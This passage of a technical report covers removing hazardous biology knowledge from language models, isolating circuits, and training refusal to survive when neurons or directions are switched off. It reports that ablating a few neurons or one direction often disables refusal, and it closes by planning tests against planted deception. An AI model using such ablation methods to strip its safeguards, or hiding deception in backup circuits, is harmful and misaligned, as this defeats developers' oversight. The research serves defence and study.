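The new experts did store some of the hazardous knowledge. Deleting them lowered Intern-S2's score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%. Putting them back into the Qwen model after RMU raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But deleting them without RMU left a score of 62.9%, which means that much of the knowledge was also in the remaining weights. REX starts by copying experts, and it appears to have left the model with two partial copies of their knowledge.

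Removal lasted better for cybersecurity. The Qwen model's score fell from 57.6% to 28.2% after deletion and RMU, then rose to only 35.9% with further training.

### Overlap between harmful and useful science

Developers who choose where a model stores a subject still have to decide what belongs to that subject. Cloud and colleagues point out that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. A narrow filter could therefore leave enough for a capable model to work out the rest, while a broad one could make the model useless for biology. They hope gradient routing will allow a better compromise, but don't expect it to avoid the conflict.

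REX shows that deletion and RMU together removed more of the hazardous knowledge than RMU alone, but also much more ordinary biology. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on exam questions in biology and health after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two scores were 83.2% and 84.2%.

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from their models with little effect on knowledge of biology, so closely related sciences can sometimes be separated. But their models were small, and medicine may be easier to separate from biology than vaccine research is from weapons research, since those two can use the same techniques.

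### Knowledge that a model can infer or read

Maiwald and colleagues tested how much a model can infer from the training data that remains after some is removed. They trained protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in proteins the way other models predict missing words. They left all virus proteins out of some models' training data, then tested how well each model could predict the effects of mutations.

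The filtered models had never seen viral proteins, but their predictions on them still improved as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. On average, they gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered models, so filtering became more effective with size. The effect varied widely between viruses. At 3 billion weights, filtering greatly reduced performance on the family that includes HIV and barely affected the family that includes influenza. For someone with the missing sequences, restoring the lost performance on viral proteins would cost at most about $79 in computing power.

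A model can also use dangerous information that it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail even with the passage in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

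O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a model the right passage could read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for simple factual questions than for planning an experiment or fixing one that has failed. A person with the right papers may still need a capable model to make use of them, and deleting the facts from the model's weights doesn't remove its ability to reason about papers it is given.

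## Whether safety-relevant circuits can be isolated

If dangerous knowledge stays in a model's weights, or a user supplies it in the prompt, the developer has to rely on the model refusing to help. Researchers therefore want to find the parts of a model that produce refusal and learn how easily those parts could fail. So far, the circuits they have isolated most fully are for much simpler behaviours, such as closing a quotation mark.

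### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a set of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is *sufficient* for the behaviour by switching off everything else, and whether it is *necessary* by switching off only the circuit. They usually switch a part off by holding it at its average activity rather than at zero, which removes information about the current text but keeps the inputs to the rest of the model at a normal size.

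Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, score both tests using the model's margin, which is the amount by which it scores right answers above wrong ones:

sufficiency = margin with only the circuit / margin of the whole model

necessity = margin of the whole model − margin without the circuit

Suppose the whole model has a margin of 4. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 3.6, its sufficiency is 90%. If removing the circuit lowers the margin to 0.5, the drop of 3.5 is its necessity. If the model had a second circuit for the same job, the first could have the same sufficiency but a necessity close to zero. By contrast, the model needed the attention heads that Bair and colleagues found for school maths, but those heads were far from enough to do maths by themselves.

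### Training with most weights at zero

Circuits in ordinary models tend to be large, partly because superposition makes single neurons respond to several unrelated features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this in small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set nearly all the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

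They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Switching off a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

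One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and needs only nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

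A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure outside the original test is better evidence that the researchers understand the circuit than finding a small circuit is.

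Sparse models built with this method need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The team has also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. On harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

To study an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the matching change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer model, and they show that the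 two models share a signal but not that they share a whole circuit.

### Single weights and ordinary models

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of weights that hold across all the text a model handles. They deleted one weight at a time, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to recognise such places. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

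They then tested each program on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only in the places the program identified undid at least 75% of the harm from deleting it, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The fairest comparison is between 9.6% and 1.5%, because those two models had the same design and training text. Most weights failed even in the sparse models, and the programs describe when a weight matters without explaining what it does.

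Yan and colleagues avoid training a sparse model from the start. They approximate an existing weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Here aᵢ is a column of A and bᵢ is a row of B. Each piece aᵢbᵢ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can switch it off separately. The pieces have the same form as the tables that store facts in an associative memory, but most of their entries are zero.

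The experiments covered four simple tasks, such as choosing a pronoun that matches a name or choosing a number greater than an earlier one. The resulting circuits generally needed fewer connections than those from rival methods, and building the replacement matrices took less than 1% as much data. The results extend to a model with 27 billion weights, but the experiments on models that large replaced only one matrix. The rest of the model kept working normally during the sufficiency test, so these circuits are sufficient only when the rest of the model is working too.

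Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small. After brief retraining, the model predicted text as well as one trained from scratch with equally few nonzero weights, and the retraining used only about 0.7% as much text as training from scratch. They also found that some of the pieces interact, so switching them off one at a time can miss their combined effect.

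Each of these behaviours has one right answer, usually a single token. Refusal is much harder to study because a model has to recognise harmful requests on any subject and in any wording.

### Training refusal to survive damage

Refusal in current models often depends on a small share of their neurons. Those neurons may not be sufficient for refusal, but losing them can disable it. In 2026, several teams tried to train models without this weakness.

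During further training, these methods switch off the parts that refusal depends on most, so that the model has to learn to refuse without them. They switch those parts back on afterwards.

In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) keep the most important neurons switched off throughout this training. They also switch off a random 15% of the others at each step, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) switch off the important neurons gradually. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) update their list of important neurons every 200 steps, because training changes which ones matter.

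The table shows how often models gave harmful answers after researchers removed neurons important for refusal. The figures for Dashtbani and Dmitrienko are average scores out of 100, which give partial credit for partly harmful answers. The teams used different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Training method | Model | Before the new training | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
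| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 3% |
| Xie and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 56% | 2% |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | Llama-3-8B | 81 | 11 |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | Llama-3.2-3B | 74 | 33 |
| NeuronGuard | Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 4% |
| NeuronGuard | Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 2% |

Some of the improvement comes from more training on refusals. After losing the neurons, the original Qwen model in the first row gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests, while the fully retrained one gave 9. Versions that left out one or both kinds of switching off gave only 21 to 38, so most of the gain in that experiment didn't require the complete method.

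Choosing the right neurons made more difference in a Gemma model that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested. Its score fell from 71 to 52 when they trained it on refusals with no neurons switched off, and to 50 when they switched off random neurons. It fell to 38 when they switched off the important neurons all at once, and to 23 when they did so gradually.

The NeuronGuard team found that using a fixed list of neurons raised the success rate of neuron removal on Llama from 4% to 29%. However, the fixed list also came from a different selection method, which may explain part of the increase. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko got good results from a single list.

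These models had not learned to refuse everything. After losing the neurons, the Qwen model that Xie and colleagues trained still answered all the harmless requests in their test. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that wrongful refusals rose from 2% to 4% in one model and stayed level or fell in the other three. They didn't test whether refusal survives when someone deliberately trains the model to stop refusing.

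### Neurons and directions

Refusal can be spread over many neurons and still depend on a single direction in the model's activations. When Xie and colleagues removed one such direction from their modified Qwen model, it complied with 289 of 313 harmful requests, compared with 299 for the original model under the same test. Their method worked much better on a LLaMA model, reducing the number from 133 to 17.

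Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, cite earlier evidence that ordinary models have several directions related to refusal, but show that losing one is often enough to disable refusal. To make refusal depend less on any one direction, they train a model in ten rounds. Each round identifies another direction that refusal depends on, then trains the model to refuse without that direction or any of the earlier ones.

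In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, each round of training had removed only the newest direction, so the model could still rely on the earlier ones. Removing all ten from that model raised the share to 97%. Both models had several directions that could cause refusal, but only the first model could refuse reliably without them.

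The researchers also added each direction to the first model's internal numbers while it read harmless requests. Three of the ten made it refuse more than 90% of the time, which is some evidence that these three are sufficient to cause refusal, at least when the rest of the model is working normally. The last five directions were barely active in any of the prompts the researchers examined. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had by then learned to refuse in some way that single directions don't capture, which would mean that refusal became more robust partly because it became harder to find.

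### Backup neurons

Switching off one part at a time can greatly underestimate how many parts support a behaviour. Suppose a model refuses whenever a signal reaches 5. Neuron A supplies 10. Neuron B supplies nothing while A is active, but 8 when A is off. The signal is 8 without A and 10 without B, so the model still refuses in both tests and each neuron seems unnecessary. If both are off, the signal is zero and the model no longer refuses.

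Measuring B's importance in the intact model would also fail to detect it, because B does nothing there. Researchers can detect such backups only by testing again after the first removal. When Xie and colleagues did this in a model they had trained, the model still refused after two rounds of removal, and a different set of neurons became important each time. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tripled the number of neurons they removed, to about 15% of the candidates, and scores for harmful answers in their four models rose only to between 25 and 39.

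This evidence comes from models trained to have backups. In an ordinary model, if removing a small share of neurons disables refusal, any backups must be too weak to make up for the loss. Other neurons may still contribute to refusal, so the necessary neurons may not be the whole circuit. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that methods for detecting these neurons miss some and wrongly include others. They also acknowledge that they haven't directly measured how widely refusal is spread in their models.

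### Safety after compression

Ordinary compression can also weaken refusal unintentionally. Von Rad and colleagues measured safety, fairness and privacy in the compressed models they had tested for knowledge and reasoning. Their safety score combines resistance to prompts designed to bypass refusal, refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's, with LLaMA-3.1-8B before the slash and Qwen-2.5-7B after it.

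| Method | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, any half of the weights | 101 / 77 | 85 / 58 | 95 / 108 |
| SparseGPT, any half of the weights | 101 / 78 | 71 / 67 | 82 / 105 |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 96 / 89 | 94 / 75 | 87 / 106 |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights | 99 / 92 | 90 / 58 | 95 / 98 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98 / 93 | 68 / 103 | 96 / 102 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84 / 87 | 77 / 72 | 92 / 94 |
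| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 102 / 96 | 70 / 67 | 88 / 103 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 86 / – | 69 / – | 62 / – |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 84 / – | 75 / – | 70 / – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – / 72 | – / 124 | – / 95 |

Across the 17 compressed models, retained performance had a correlation of −0.04 with retained safety, 0.36 with retained fairness and 0.33 with retained privacy. None of these was statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so a moderate link with fairness or privacy remains possible. Truthfulness was among the qualities that did tend to be retained along with performance.

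A developer who checks only exam scores could easily miss a loss of safety. At 4 bits, GPTQ preserved almost all of LLaMA's knowledge but only 84% of its safety score, while AWQ preserved 98% of it. Safety may be lost because these methods use ordinary text, which contains few harmful requests, to choose what to protect, but von Rad and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

A high safety score can also be a sign of damage. Pruning two of every four weights with Wanda left LLaMA with 31% of its reasoning score and 96% of its safety score. A model that can barely reason may fail to give useful help with a harmful request even if it doesn't refuse. This might also explain why Qwen scored higher on safety under this pattern than when Wanda could remove any half of its weights, even though the pattern damaged its other abilities more.

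### Why refusal can be concentrated when knowledge is not

Refusal differs from the knowledge it guards because many different requests should lead to the same response. The associative memory from earlier in the report illustrates this. Suppose it stores a thousand harmful requests, with keys k₁ to k₁₀₀₀, and pairs every one with the same value v, which means "refuse". The sum of all these tables is a single table:

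vk₁ᵀ + vk₂ᵀ + … + vk₁₀₀₀ᵀ = v(k₁ + k₂ + … + k₁₀₀₀)ᵀ

Blocking the one direction v disables refusal for every request. A thousand facts about viruses have different values, so they don't combine in this way, and removing them means dealing with many directions. A real model is far more complicated, but the example shows how a safeguard can have a single point of failure even when the knowledge it protects is spread across many directions. Bair and colleagues looked for a small group of attention heads behind Llama-3.1-8B's hazardous knowledge and did not find one. Their result is consistent with the example, although studies of refusal have mostly looked at neurons or directions rather than attention heads.

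However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite 2026 work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that generating harmful text depends on a compact set of weights that researchers can prune. The two findings are compatible if those weights carry out a step common to harmful answers, while the facts are stored elsewhere. The maths heads may have a similar role in arithmetic.

### Inspection against protection

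A small circuit is easier to inspect but also easier to break. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could explain how their model closes a string because only nine connections were involved, but with so few connections, a small change could disable the circuit. Xie and colleagues make refusal harder to break by involving more neurons in it, which means there is more to examine when checking the safeguard.

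Developers could concentrate dangerous knowledge in a few weights, as selective gradient masking does, and spread refusal as widely as possible. This makes most sense for models with public weights, since outsiders can remove parts of them, but spreading refusal may help other models too. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's four models, the average success rate of ten kinds of misleading prompt fell from 42–69% to 13–33%, although the models' training included none of these prompts. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training on refusals.

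A safeguard could also be redundant without being diffuse. For example, a model might have five small circuits, each simple enough to understand and able to produce refusal by itself. Coalson and Hong's ten directions partly resemble this arrangement, though five were hardly active. An inspector would still have to find every circuit, and could easily miss one that stays inactive until another fails, as the backup example shows.

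The same tension would apply to a behaviour that developers want to remove. If a model had several backup circuits for deceiving people, removing one might change nothing, or might stop the deception only in the situations that developers tested.

### Deception and goals

There is little evidence that findings about refusal carry over to deception or to a model's goals. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues name deception, refusal and goal-seeking as behaviours that a sparse model with bridges might one day help explain, but their experiments cover only Python code.

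Refusal is unusually easy to study because developers train it deliberately, it often has standard wording, and researchers can compare harmful requests with similar harmless ones. A deceptive answer may look exactly like an honest mistake, and researchers need to know what information the model had to tell them apart. A goal is even harder to study because it may affect a model's choices in many situations without producing any particular kind of sentence. Deception and goals also don't have to pass through one shared step, as refusal seems to.

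One team of researchers could train a model to deceive in specific circumstances. A second team, which doesn't know those circumstances, would propose a circuit responsible for the deception. The first team would then remove that circuit and check whether the deception stops in new situations, whether the model still answers honestly elsewhere, and whether the deception returns through other parts of the model. Success would show that the method can find planted deception, but deception that arises during ordinary training might have a different structure.
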